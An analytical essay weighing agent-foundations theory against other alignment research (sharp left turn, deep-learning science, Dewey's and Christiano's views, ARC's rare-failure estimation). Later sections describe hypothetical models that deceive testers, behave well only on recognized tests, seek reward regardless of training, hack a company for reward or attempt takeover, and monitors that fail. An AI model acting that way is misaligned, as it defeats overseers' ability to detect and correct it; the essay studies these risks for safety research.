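| Eliciting latent knowledge | A second system, trained alongside the first, reports what the first one knows | The first system's new concepts may become unreadable to the second, unless the second goes through a left turn too and needs aligning itself |
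| AI services | Many narrow systems do useful work, and none has goals of its own | Either the systems are too limited to matter, or one of them becomes generally intelligent |
| A training method that produces skill and alignment together | Developers publish it and everyone uses it | The two go together in today's training but may come apart after the left turn |
| Agreement among companies or governments | Nobody races or cuts corners on safety | It would relieve the time pressure but would not produce a technical solution |

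Several of these objections depend on where new capabilities come from. In one dialogue, Soares imagines the researcher Vivek Hebbar suggesting that every correction during training teaches an AI something about how to succeed and something about what its makers value. On this view, enough training with a perfect measure of those values would make the AI both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all of the AI's gains come from training. An AI could also gain skills outside training, as people have through culture, and the developers' corrections would not affect that process.

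Soares thought two other plans might make AI slightly safer if somebody else solved the main problem. One was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, as researchers then practised it. The other was concept extrapolation, which Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were developing. They gave an image classifier labelled pictures in which people's expressions always matched the words written on them, and then unlabelled pictures in which they did not. The classifier had to detect that the labels could refer to either the expression or the words, and send unclear cases, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, to a person. He thought developers should certainly include this in their AI, but that it would not show them how to make a powerful system pursue the concept once a person had clarified it.

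Soares counted only about four real attempts at the problem, or five if interpretability researchers became much more ambitious. Three were supported by MIRI, including Kosoy's and Garrabrant's. The fourth was Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful. If that is right, someone who understood the common form of these concepts could find them even in an alien mind. Soares did not expect any of the attempts to succeed. He thought it slightly more plausible that interpretability would let people understand and redirect an early powerful AI than that abstractions would turn out natural enough to allow this. So he accepted the first three premises but did not infer from them that the most theoretical plan had the best chance.

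He pointed out that MIRI funded or had offered to fund nearly everyone whose work he rated this way. This could mean that MIRI chose its researchers well, or that he and the researchers shared assumptions that outsiders would question.

Cotton-Barratt, who had worked on truthful AI, replied that he and his colleagues had never meant it to solve the hard part. They hoped it would help society handle difficult problems and attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment. He said he could not yet see the hard part clearly, and worried that if he attacked it too early, he would later think his work had missed the point. He preferred to build up knowledge around the problem and return to it from time to time.

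His reply shows that someone can accept the third premise and still postpone the research it seems to require. The plans that avoid the problem also show that the premise is conditional. If companies agreed not to build an AI that could go through a left turn, they would not need to know what survives one. Even if they built one without knowing, disaster would not be certain, because the AI's motives might last through the change for reasons nobody understood. Developers need this knowledge if they intend to go ahead with good reason to expect success. This claim is weaker than "must know", but it is enough for the rest of the argument.

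### Why so few people work on it

Soares compared the few real attempts with a field trying a hundred fairly unrelated ones. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of the hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With four attempts, it would be 3.9%. If all hundred relied on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as low as 1%, so the variety of the attempts matters as much as their number.

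Wentworth offered an explanation for the shortage in a December 2024 postmortem of the field. He argued that alignment researchers drift towards problems they can make progress on, like a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Newcomers see no obvious way to start on the problems that will decide whether powerful AI is safe, so people work on something easier and still call it alignment. But in his experience some people could make progress on the hard problems, especially physicists, who often saw a way to start once they understood what made the problem hard.

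Soares had a similar impression in 2022. He thought many newcomers were studying some local feature of current models that would have little to do with future difficulties.

The best reply in the comments on Wentworth's postmortem argues for working where people can see their mistakes. The commenter doubted that physicists succeed on hard problems because of unusual talent. A grand theory in physics is hard to invent but comparatively easy to check, because physicists can run experiments or make astronomical observations. Where they cannot check, as with string theory, they argue for decades over whether the work deserves funding. The commenter argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar ones miss what matters, and that people can only tell them apart by checking them against the real system. The commenter also noticed that much agent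 theory would look the same if language models had never been invented, and took this as a sign that it had become disconnected from the systems people need to align.

Another participant thought that this exaggerated the number of plausible models, since careful modeling usually leaves only a few. But the researcher still has to choose among those few. An interpretability researcher gave a better answer. To find out whether an AI model is deceiving people, researchers first have to know what deception would look like inside it. If a pattern of activity represents how to deceive people, the model may be planning to deceive someone, or it may just be thinking about someone else who does. More experiments of the same kind would not settle this, because the researchers are missing a concept.

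Wentworth may well be right that researchers prefer tractable problems, but this doesn't show that those problems are the wrong ones to work on. Newton's mechanics and Turing's theory of computation both aimed at general understanding, and both gave people ways to find errors, through observation in Newton's case and proof in Turing's. In agent theory, a proof can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a trained AI satisfies them. The commenter's objection counts mostly against the fourth premise and doesn't affect the third.

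### Whether ideal agents describe real ones

The fourth premise is supported by the idea that minds may become more alike in some respects as they become more capable. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange it prefers. A trader can repeat this cycle of exchanges indefinitely and collect three pennies each time. An agent that notices this and can change itself has a reason to remove the cycle from its preferences. If enough mistakes of this kind disappear as a mind becomes more capable, a theory of agents that don't make them will describe strong minds better than weak ones. Agent theorists look especially for reflectively stable designs, which an agent that has them would not want to change after thinking it through.

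This argument supports conclusions about the form of a mind's preferences more than about their content. An AI that wants diamonds and one that wants to be honest could both avoid paying the trader. The theory might predict that each would protect its goal once it could, but the makers also need to know which goal their training produced and whether that goal will still mean the same thing when the AI has better concepts. An account of ideal agents therefore answers only part of the question in the third premise.

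Agent theorists can sometimes prove that a property lasts. A commenter on Soares's review claimed to have designed an agent that would eventually at least match human intelligence and that provably would not try to kill everyone if its maker set one parameter high enough. The commenter accepted that the agent was impossible to run in its current form and might need enormously long training, but considered these problems for computer scientists, not philosophers. The proof also assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the truth about the world, an assumption that an embedded agent cannot meet.

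Another commenter wanted a proof that any AI designed by a formally verified AI would also be verified. The safety property would then survive even if the system completely redesigned itself. Löb's theorem, which made the five-and-ten agent take the wrong bill, is also an obstacle here. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is considering building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. To trust the successor, the agent wants to prove, for any action, "if the successor can prove that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, an agent that uses the same proof system can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. But the successor was meant to find safe actions that the agent had not worked out.

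This is agent theory at its most relevant, because it identifies a difficulty that any AI reasoning this way would face, whatever it was made of. But current systems do not choose actions by searching for formal proofs, so we can learn little from the theorem about how they would treat a successor.

In answer to the complaint that theorists study agents nobody could build, one theorist wrote that their real subject is the agents around us, including people, animals, markets and language models. Researchers work with ideal agents, on this account, mostly because the mathematics for realistic ones does not exist yet. Starting with ideal agents is sensible, but it also means that the fourth premise describes what the theory may become, and so depends heavily on the fifth.

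### Studying neural networks in general

The 2023 forum post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* accepts much of the motivation for agent theory but recommends the science of deep learning, which looks for general principles of how neural networks learn. The writer considers a sharp left turn relatively unlikely but thinks alignment researchers should concentrate on such cases, because disaster is much more likely if methods found by trial and error fail to generalize. This is close to Wentworth's argument about iteration, though Wentworth favours theory.

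The post compares research programmes by what they assume about future AI. People who experiment on current language models assume that future AI will closely resemble them, and may be wrong. Agent theorists assume little more than that future AI will be an agent, which is safer but gives them little to work with. The writer proposes assuming that future AI will be a neural network. If that holds, a general law about neural networks would still apply after the left turn, even if no particular alignment method still worked. The writer even considers this assumption safer than those of some agent theory, since people disagree about whether future AI will behave like the ideal agents in the mathematics.

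Researchers in this area had some early results. One group trained an image-recognition network, removed most of its connections, reset the rest to their starting values and trained those alone. The smaller network was 20% of the original size and performed about as well. Other work tried to explain why training tends to find simple solutions. Researchers have also used singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, to help find separate circuits in a network that would each generalize differently from the training data.

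The result with the most direct bearing on the left turn is the quantization model of neural scaling. It holds that a network learns a series of separate skills, or quanta, and learns the most useful ones first. Suppose that the *k*-th skill lowers the network's prediction error by an amount proportional to 1/*k*². When it has learned *n* skills, the error it could still remove is proportional to

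1/(*n*+1)² + 1/(*n*+2)² + … ≈ 1/*n*

Learning ten times as many skills therefore leaves about a tenth as much removable error. The error falls smoothly even though each skill is learned all at once, which is another way a steady average can hide sudden changes.

The post concludes that a network is unlikely to discover a simple core of general intelligence late in training. If a small set of skills could bring such large gains, the network would have learned it early. This is a good example of the kind of result the third premise requires, since it would apply to networks much larger than any that researchers have studied. But the result concerns skills that reduce prediction error during training, whereas Soares and Byrnes mainly expect the dangerous gains to come from what an AI works out for itself. An AI could therefore remain a neural network throughout its left turn and still gain most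 of its new abilities in a way the quantization model does not describe.

The writer's other, stronger argument is that many different goals can fit the same training data, and which one a network ends up with depends on how it learns. A general theory of agents can't determine which, because the question arises only for AI made by training. The science of deep learning studies this question directly as inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. According to *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, every practical alignment technique looks like an existing deep-learning technique with different data. If so, knowing which values a method instils requires knowing how networks generalize from data.

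A commenter on the 2023 post thought that agent theorists would look further ahead. In this view, human values have to survive when a trained network replaces people as the most intelligent thing on Earth, and again when that network is replaced by whatever it builds, which might be handwritten code or use some other learning rule. Stopping progress before the second change would be as hard as stopping it now. An optimist could reply that by then an aligned network would be doing the research, including research on agents, but the science of deep learning would first have to help people produce that network.

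### Generality against tractability

The post describes its main point as a trade-off. More assumptions make it easier to prove or measure something, but also make it more likely that the result won't apply to the AI that matters. In the sum over possible worlds, F was the chance that extra work finds a usable theory in time. We can split it into two parts:

F = A × S

A is the chance that the research makes true assumptions about the AI that matters, and S is the chance that the extra work finds something usable in time if they are true. Here is an example with invented numbers for three projects of equal cost:

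| Research | Chance its assumptions hold (A) | Chance of a usable result if they do (S) | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on one current model | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Science of deep learning | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Agent theory | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% |

Agent theory has the safest assumptions here and the lowest F. Since A can't exceed 100% and the science of deep learning already has 70%, perfect generality would give agent theory an advantage of at most a factor of 1.4 (1/0.7). Differences in S have no such limit. With these numbers, a researcher would prefer agent theory for its generality only if they put the chance that the decisive AI will be a neural network of a familiar kind below 24%.

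Someone who accepts the first premise may well have such doubts. The left turn is supposed to happen when AI changes so much that earlier methods fail, and a change of design could cause this. So the 70% should be the chance that the assumption holds if there is a left turn, which may be lower than the chance that it holds overall. The post treats current research as most valuable if AI arrives soon, which is also when the assumption is most likely to hold. A person who expects powerful AI late and by a new route, as Kosoy does, should put less weight on the assumption.

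The number of people already working on a problem also matters. A commenter on *Science of Deep Learning*, a forum post proposing a research agenda, ranked such research among the least useful things that people interested in alignment could do, below both foundational theory and interpretability. Several academic fields already want to know why machine learning works, so another alignment researcher would add little.

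Cotton-Barratt's box-shaped distribution shows how large this effect could be. With 200 researcher-years already spent on agent theory and an upper limit of a million, another hundred had a 4.8% chance of success. If the science of deep learning has already received 5,000 researcher-years and has the same upper limit, another hundred has a chance of ln(1.02)/ln(200), or 0.37%, about a thirteenth as much. If the subject is much easier and the upper limit is 20,000, the chance is 1.4%. Greater tractability could make up for the crowding, but only if the subject were easier still. These distributions also assume that any total between the present effort and the limit might suffice.

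The subject is also far from what the third premise requires. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper, argues that researchers should study how models develop during training instead of correcting them afterwards. It proposes three stages of maturity for such a science, in which researchers learn first to predict results from early signs in training, then to intervene when training goes wrong, and finally to design training that guarantees the properties they want. According to the paper, scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and the resources used to train it, have reached the first stage. Makers with only one try would need the last stage, or something close to it, for a property much harder to measure than performance.

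The comparison therefore favours the science of deep learning for explaining how training produces goals, but it leaves unclear which subject an additional researcher should work on. The 2023 post also concedes that its preferred science would not tell people what an ideal AI should aim for. Agent theorists have thought more about that, although Soares thinks choosing the aim is the easier part of the problem.

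### Whether the theory could arrive in time

Soares estimated that work like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's, continued at the previous decade's pace, would take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He estimated that three to six people were doing such work. A century of work by that many people is 300 to 600 researcher-years, which fifty people could do in six to twelve years if the work divided neatly. Soares hoped that one of the fifty might find an idea that unravelled the whole problem, or that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to others, but he did not claim that the work would divide neatly. Even so, his estimate makes the fifth premise seem less absurd than a wait of a century would, because much of the delay comes from how few people were working.

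Some evidence suggests that theory tends to come late in this field. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, observes that reliable technology in the traditional sciences usually grows out of theoretical understanding, while modern AI has advanced mostly by trial, error and measured performance. People who build powerful AI this way will not have to wait for a theory of it, so theorists cannot count on extra time if they need it.

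In *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, David Manheim (2023) responded to the worry, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, that too little time remains for agent theory to have a significant effect. He called that conclusion premature at best. He argued that foundational work is also useful for prosaic alignment, so some of its benefits can come before the theory is finished.

A mathematician who works on other parts of AI safety gave a different defence of agent theory in the comments on Manheim's post. They picture alignment as a series of waves, in which solving one problem only brings people to the next. The first wave is getting language models not to say offensive things. People can foresee one or two more, but their intuitions will probably be of little use for the later ones. The mathematician compares this to physics, where everyday intuition failed at very small scales and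 physicists came to depend on abstract mathematics, which eventually gave them new intuitions. Later AI systems may also be closer to ideal agents. Agent theory would then be one of the few guides to the fourth wave and beyond, and the mathematician thinks it would be foolish to prepare only for the first three.

To see roughly what this defence requires, suppose that methods developed on today's models prevent 90% of failures in the first wave and lose half their effect with each new wave, while a general theory would prevent 20% in every wave. The methods prevent 45% in the second wave, 22.5% in the third and 11% in the fourth, which is the first wave where the theory prevents more. If people have an 80% chance of surviving each of the first three waves, they have a 51% chance of reaching the fourth. Most of the work should probably go into the early waves, but if hardly anyone is preparing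 for the fourth, a few more people working on it could do a lot of good.

Under this defence, theorists would also have until the fourth wave to finish. But waves that come one after another, with time to learn between them, are roughly what people who doubt a left turn expect. A sharp left turn would bring several of the later waves at once, making the theory more necessary and leaving less time to develop it. The waves can justify some mathematical work as insurance, but the extra time they allow isn't available in an argument that assumes a sharp left turn.

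AI might shorten the century by doing some of the mathematics. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post from 2026, reports that amateurs were successfully using GPT to prove theorems that would make a mathematician's career. This evidence is anecdotal, and the mathematicians in the post were mostly worried about their jobs, but it bears on the fifth premise in two ways. Proofs that took theorists months might soon take hours, and AI that good at mathematics suggests that the deadline is close.

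AI could help agent theory enormously if the theory mainly lacked proofs, but it would help less if the theory mainly lacks good definitions. The proof that an agent takes five dollars instead of ten is only a few lines long once someone has described the agent. The hard part is defining what it should mean for an agent to consider an action it will not take, and a computer cannot check whether a definition captures the right idea. Judging that takes the kind of discernment that Byrnes thought AI models could not yet build on by themselves.

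### What follows if the later premises are weak

If the first three premises hold and the fourth fails, the makers of powerful AI still need to understand something about how minds change as they become more capable, but studying ideal agents is the wrong way to learn it. The argument would then support whatever research could provide that understanding, such as the science of deep learning or a much more ambitious kind of interpretability.

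Mathematical work also doesn't have to be agent theory. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for ARIA, a British government research agency, proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to ensure that AI does good without harm. This requires a precise description of what the AI acts on, but does not obviously require a general theory of AI agents. In August 2026, ARIA moved this area of research into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

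If the fourth premise holds and the fifth fails, the makers need a theory they will not have. The argument then supports not building the AI, or delaying until they have the theory. It gives little support to another year of work on theorems unless the delay is likely. Yudkowsky takes a similar position on engineers who have no theory of an immortality virus.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because a theory could be relevant and achievable while another project would do more good with the same researcher. "Priority" in the last step refers to marginal value, and the first five premises don't establish how much an extra researcher would add to agent theory or to competing projects.

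Some researchers are trying to connect theory with trained systems, which would strengthen the fourth premise without giving up generality. A commenter on *Why theorems*, a forum post defending formal work, hopes to prove which properties a training environment selects for, and then to design environments that select for safe ones. Such a theorem would describe the process that produces agents, so it could help explain which goals a system ends up with, as well as what ideal agents have in common.

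*A perspective on AI safety*, an essay on a researcher's personal site, proposes starting from measured regularities, such as scaling laws, and stating them as explicit assumptions. Researchers would derive defences whose guarantees are only as strong as those assumptions, and then attack the defences. When one broke, they could tell whether the algorithm was faulty or the assumption was false. This would give theorists the feedback that Wentworth's critic found missing. It helps less with the left turn, because under the first premise, we should expect regularities that hold in every current model to fail. But researchers who had written down their assumptions would at least know which ones to watch as models improved.

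## Why researchers who expect gradual progress rate agent theory lower

People who expect AI to improve gradually usually reject the first premise of the theory-first argument, that alignment methods will stop working at a sharp left turn. They may still think AI is very dangerous, but their expectation lowers all three factors in the value of agent theory. If problems appear early and in milder forms, researchers can experiment on them and may solve them without a general theory, which lowers N, the chance that people would succeed with the theory and fail without it. If powerful AI is a scaled-up version of today's models, its makers will want methods that fit those models, which lowers U, the chance that they would use the theory. And if AI systems become good researchers while people can still check their work, they could develop much of the theory themselves. A human theorist working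 today then adds less to the chance of having it in time, which is F.

Working on agent theory also leaves researchers less time for experiments, which look more valuable the more their results carry over to later systems.

### Dewey's assessment of MIRI's research

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of this kind that included numerical estimates. It covered the part of MIRI's research that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which makes up much of what the field now calls agent foundations. He took its aim to be a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency aside. The result might look like AIXI, modified for an agent that is part of its own world and that other agents can predict or threaten.

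Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this research, then fell back on a simple one. People may be unable to intervene once an AI is capable enough, so even minor design mistakes could be catastrophic. Designers will probably make many mistakes if they lack a satisfying account of how the AI should reason, so they need that account first.

He agreed with much of this. He expected that for some advanced systems there would be a point after which nobody could intervene, and he found AIXI unsatisfying for the same reasons as MIRI. But he disagreed about whether agent theory would supply the account that designers need.

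He knew of no one who had used a complete description of ideal reasoning to fix or explain a problem in a real AI system. He thought that if such descriptions were going to help with advanced AI, some early ones should already help with current AI, especially if current and advanced AI were similar. Researchers may be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal reasoner, but the description could be too far removed from how the network works to show how it might fail.

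Dewey also rated the work lower because few AI researchers were enthusiastic about it. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviewers saw little potential in the papers to reduce the risks of advanced AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Dewey himself thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

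He gave a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he took other research into account. Doubts about whether the theory would apply therefore lowered his estimate more than other research did. He thought it was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the AI of the time, and much of his remaining credence came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different. By that reasoning, the success of neural networks since 2017 should lower the figure further.

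Dewey preferred an approach he called learning to reason from humans. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The AI would also learn to recognize unfamiliar situations, where it would act cautiously and consult people more. It would not need to imitate human judgement perfectly, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

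Later developments have been mixed for this proposal. Language models learn a great deal from human writing and ratings, but developers now also train them heavily on tasks where a computer checks the final answer. This rewards any reasoning that gets the right result, even if a person wouldn't endorse it.

Dewey's other argument relies most directly on gradual progress. He thought that if a lack of basic understanding leaves AI exposed to many unforeseen problems, some of them would probably show up in earlier systems. Researchers could then recognize the need for something like agent theory and turn to it. He accepted that this might not happen, because some failures appear only in very capable systems and others might appear too late or be hard to interpret.

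Soares, in his reply, questioned how much early warning would help. He expected a safety-conscious team without good theory to fail most often in undramatic ways. It might be unable to build powerful AI at all, or it might see plainly that its system was misaligned but not find a way to align it in a reasonable time. He compared early design mistakes to a decision made in the 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. People have long known about the problem, but so much software depends on that decision that it is hard to undo. Expecting gradual progress therefore lowers N only to the extent that researchers can fix the problems they see early.

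### The AI that people can already describe

Dewey's alternative drew heavily on Christiano, who argued for prosaic alignment in a 2016 essay. Christiano called AI "prosaic" if it could do what people do but people had developed it without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build such AI, and argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

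One reason was that researchers could start work on aligning prosaic AI immediately. Because prosaic AI involves no new principles, access to it might let them work several times faster but would not give them new ideas. If they couldn't do useful work on it in 2016, they would probably still be stuck when it arrived.

Researchers who expected gradual progress did not know the details of powerful AI's design, but Christiano argued that there was a limit to how much this reduced the value of their work. Suppose that powerful AI will use one of four designs, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and that an alignment method for one is useless for the others. A researcher who works on the most likely design has a 40% chance of choosing correctly, so knowing the design in advance would make her work at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as valuable. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability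 of the most likely design.

Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within fifteen years as if it arrived later. If the chance of early arrival is 25%, that case accounts for (0.25 × 10)/(0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1), or 77%, of the work's expected value. AI is also most likely to be prosaic if it arrives early.

MIRI's researchers thought aligning such AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody should be confident of this, because it is a claim about every method anyone might ever find. If it was true, strong evidence for it would be extremely valuable, since people would know they had to coordinate to avoid building such AI instead of hoping to catch up later.

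This approach is less general than agent theory, but it has a definite object of study. That was a gamble in 2016, but in *Returning to ARC* (2026) Christiano writes that the essay reads as a good description of AI in 2026. He expects the changes between today's systems and broadly superhuman ones to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He also thinks that in 2016 he focused too much on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding, which he now believes should be the large majority of alignment work.

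Christiano did not think prosaic AI would be safe by default. In the essay, he imagined a company run entirely by AI that has learned to maximize profit. Its shareholders benefit as long as they can control it and the law can restrain it, but nobody knows how to make such a system pursue what people want instead of some easily measured quantity. He thought people would probably cope if prosaic AI appeared the next day, but with an unreasonably high risk of disaster.

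Christiano also asks less of a solution than MIRI does. According to AI Impacts, MIRI takes success to mean guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wants to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when they built it. Meeting MIRI's standard would almost require a theory that covers every later mind, but under Christiano's each generation can solve part of the problem. He also expects several chances for something to go right, even if one thing goes wrong.

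### Whether theory can wait

Researchers who expect gradual progress often hope for what some call an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to take over much of alignment research. Agent theory would then matter mainly if this plan failed, or if people needed it to check the AI's work.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which mostly supports basic research. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), he wrote that some of this research is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment MVPs don't work, if sharp left turns are more likely than he expects, or if there is more time before powerful AI. He still preferred MATS's mixture of about half basic and half applied research.

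A commenter on *Why I funded PIBBSS* doubted that the research would help even in those cases. The commenter argued that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier and that all the prominent approaches rely on one. Companies would use those approaches because they are easier, whatever agent theorists had discovered, so people would probably be fine after a slow takeoff and would die after a fast one. The commenter saw two unlikely ways to avoid this outcome. Someone might find evidence of a coming fast takeoff strong enough to make companies stop, or agent theorists might find a method so good that companies would prefer it even if they expected a slow takeoff. If the commenter is right, U is low in the worlds where N is high. The same argument applies to any method that is harder to use than its rivals and helps only in a disaster its users don't expect.

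Kidd answered that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than how soon powerful AI would arrive and how likely sharp left turns were. If takeoff was fast, he wasn't sure whether it would be best to work on designs that are provably safe on the first attempt or to do the same research as before, but faster. He thought agent theory would be most useful in two situations. One was an AI winter, a long slump in progress that would give people time to design reliable agents. In the other, people would build alignment MVPs, agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and use those AIs to research how to align it. Existing agent theory would then help human overseers judge what the AIs produced.

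The commenter found the moratorium argument the most persuasive case for agent theory, but replied that a moratorium would suddenly give people much more time than they had expected. The commenter thought projects that take a long time to produce results should wait until people know they have that time, because the decisive period still seemed likely to come soon.

If overseers need years of training, waiting to train them reduces the oversight they can provide. Suppose a three-year moratorium has a 10% chance of happening, and learning agent theory well enough to judge an AI's work takes two years. Someone who trains beforehand can oversee the AIs for all three years, while someone who starts training when the moratorium begins can oversee them for only one. Training early therefore takes two years away from other work and adds, on average, 0.2 years of oversight. It is worthwhile only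 if a year of oversight during the moratorium is worth more than ten times a year of other work now. That is possible if each overseer guides thousands of AI researchers, but not if the AIs can mostly check one another.

The commenter said the answer depended on how much of the remaining work was conceptual. If the AIs mostly had to work out the consequences of existing concepts, overseers would need less preparation. If the problem required a long series of new concepts, the answer would depend on how quickly people lost the ability to judge ideas more advanced than their own. The commenter thought both questions were very hard to settle, and so hesitated to bet on the argument.

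Christiano is more doubtful than the commenter that the thinking can wait. In *Returning to ARC* he expects that if current methods break down, efforts to slow AI will probably gain months or years, not decades, and that immediate threats will occupy much of people's attention. AI may still be poor at conceptual research, producing work that looks good in the short term, and people may not understand its solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to rely on them. He doesn't think extra time makes preparation unnecessary. This is a good argument for preparing some kind of theory early, but a weaker one for agent theory, which Soares thought would take a century at the pace research was then moving.

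### Mathematical theory for the worst case

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He prepares for that situation through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded and returned to lead in 2026. ARC does mathematical theory, although he is one of the best-known advocates of gradual takeoff.

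Christiano worries that current methods could all fail together, even without a jump in capabilities. Capable models may always end up seeking whatever training rewards, however researchers try to influence what they learn. Researchers who build monitoring systems expect them to stop working once people can't recognize malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Better tests may detect a problem without providing a way to fix it. Christiano thinks a model that hacks into a company to earn a reward could become one that tries to overthrow a government just by getting smarter.

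ARC studies failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching it. A deceptive model is even harder to catch, because it may behave well on every test that it recognizes. ARC therefore wants to estimate how often a model will fail by analysing its internal calculations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that the analysis could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would use it to make the estimate. Most research on the inside of neural networks instead aims at a partial understanding that humans can follow.

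An example in Michael Winer's 2026 account of the agenda for ARC shows how this differs from testing. Suppose we want to know whether the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We score each number +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and want the average score. We check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with an even count and 480 with an odd count, for a total of +40. In ordinary sampling, we assume that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, and estimate an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04.

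ARC's kind of estimate starts from the structure of the problem. Even and odd cases should be about equally common, and one number's score has no apparent connection to another's. The surplus of 40 is therefore only a fact about the numbers we checked, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It could be badly wrong, because nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated. ARC conjectures that whenever such an estimate fails, the failure has an explanation that could be used to correct the estimate.

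If we treat a model in the same way, its good behaviour on the inputs we tested isn't evidence about how it behaves on the others. ARC can therefore work without assuming that a model is honest, so its approach covers the worst case, a dishonest model, which testing handles badly. It hopes to watch a network during training, record each new structure as it forms, use those records to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the network until the estimate is low enough. It wants to watch the training because a finished network might be as hard to analyse as a deliberately scrambled program. Most cryptographers think that a program could be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code would show someone nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

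ARC has made progress on the simplest version of the problem, in which networks have random weights and receive random inputs. For certain small networks of this kind, its algorithm estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve its methods for such networks. Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using such structure to improve estimates. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining the behaviour it would train for.

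Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets, that everything a network does has an explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. He thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and expects its work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These figures would fit together if, say, success removed 60% of the risk and ARC's work in these years accounted for a third of the 10% chance, since 0.6 × 0.033 is about 2%. If the goals are out of reach, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

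If these estimates are roughly right, they make a strong case for theory even if there is no sharp left turn. *ARC's research agenda*, a 2026 review by a mathematician moving into AI safety, calls ARC's central problem the sharp left turn, but it uses the term to mean catastrophic failures too rare for sampling to detect. This is broader than Soares's use, because a model that improved smoothly can still have rare failures.

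ARC's theory also avoids most of Dewey's objections to MIRI's. It is about the kind of neural networks that companies train, so developers could use it without changing how they build AI. Researchers can also check each estimate against a real network. Expecting gradual progress lowers the value of studying ideal agents much more than it lowers the value of mathematics.

### Which arguments for agent theory survive

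In *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, Issa Rice (writing as riceissa, 2020) tried to find out what people disagreed about when they argued over MIRI's research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD). He found that defenders made several different arguments for the research and that critics often answered one the defenders weren't making. He later expanded the post with David Manheim, and *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four cases for the research.

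| Case | What agent theory would provide | Does the case make it the top priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Better understanding of some topics relevant to safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency and reasoning, without which alignment is hopeless | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an AI from | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any AI will behave, however people built it | Yes |

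According to Rice and Manheim, agent theory is the top priority only if AI safety matters, research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three stronger cases for it is correct. Someone who expects gradual progress and thinks the machine-learning research is promising can therefore reject all three cases without examining the theorems. This helps explain why opinions on the pace of AI predict opinions of agent theory so well.

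Agent theory can still be incidentally useful if progress is gradual, because that claim involves no comparison with other research. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions could go wrong. But even this modest case is disputed, since Dai himself stopped working on decision theory partly because it might speed up AI more than it helped alignment.

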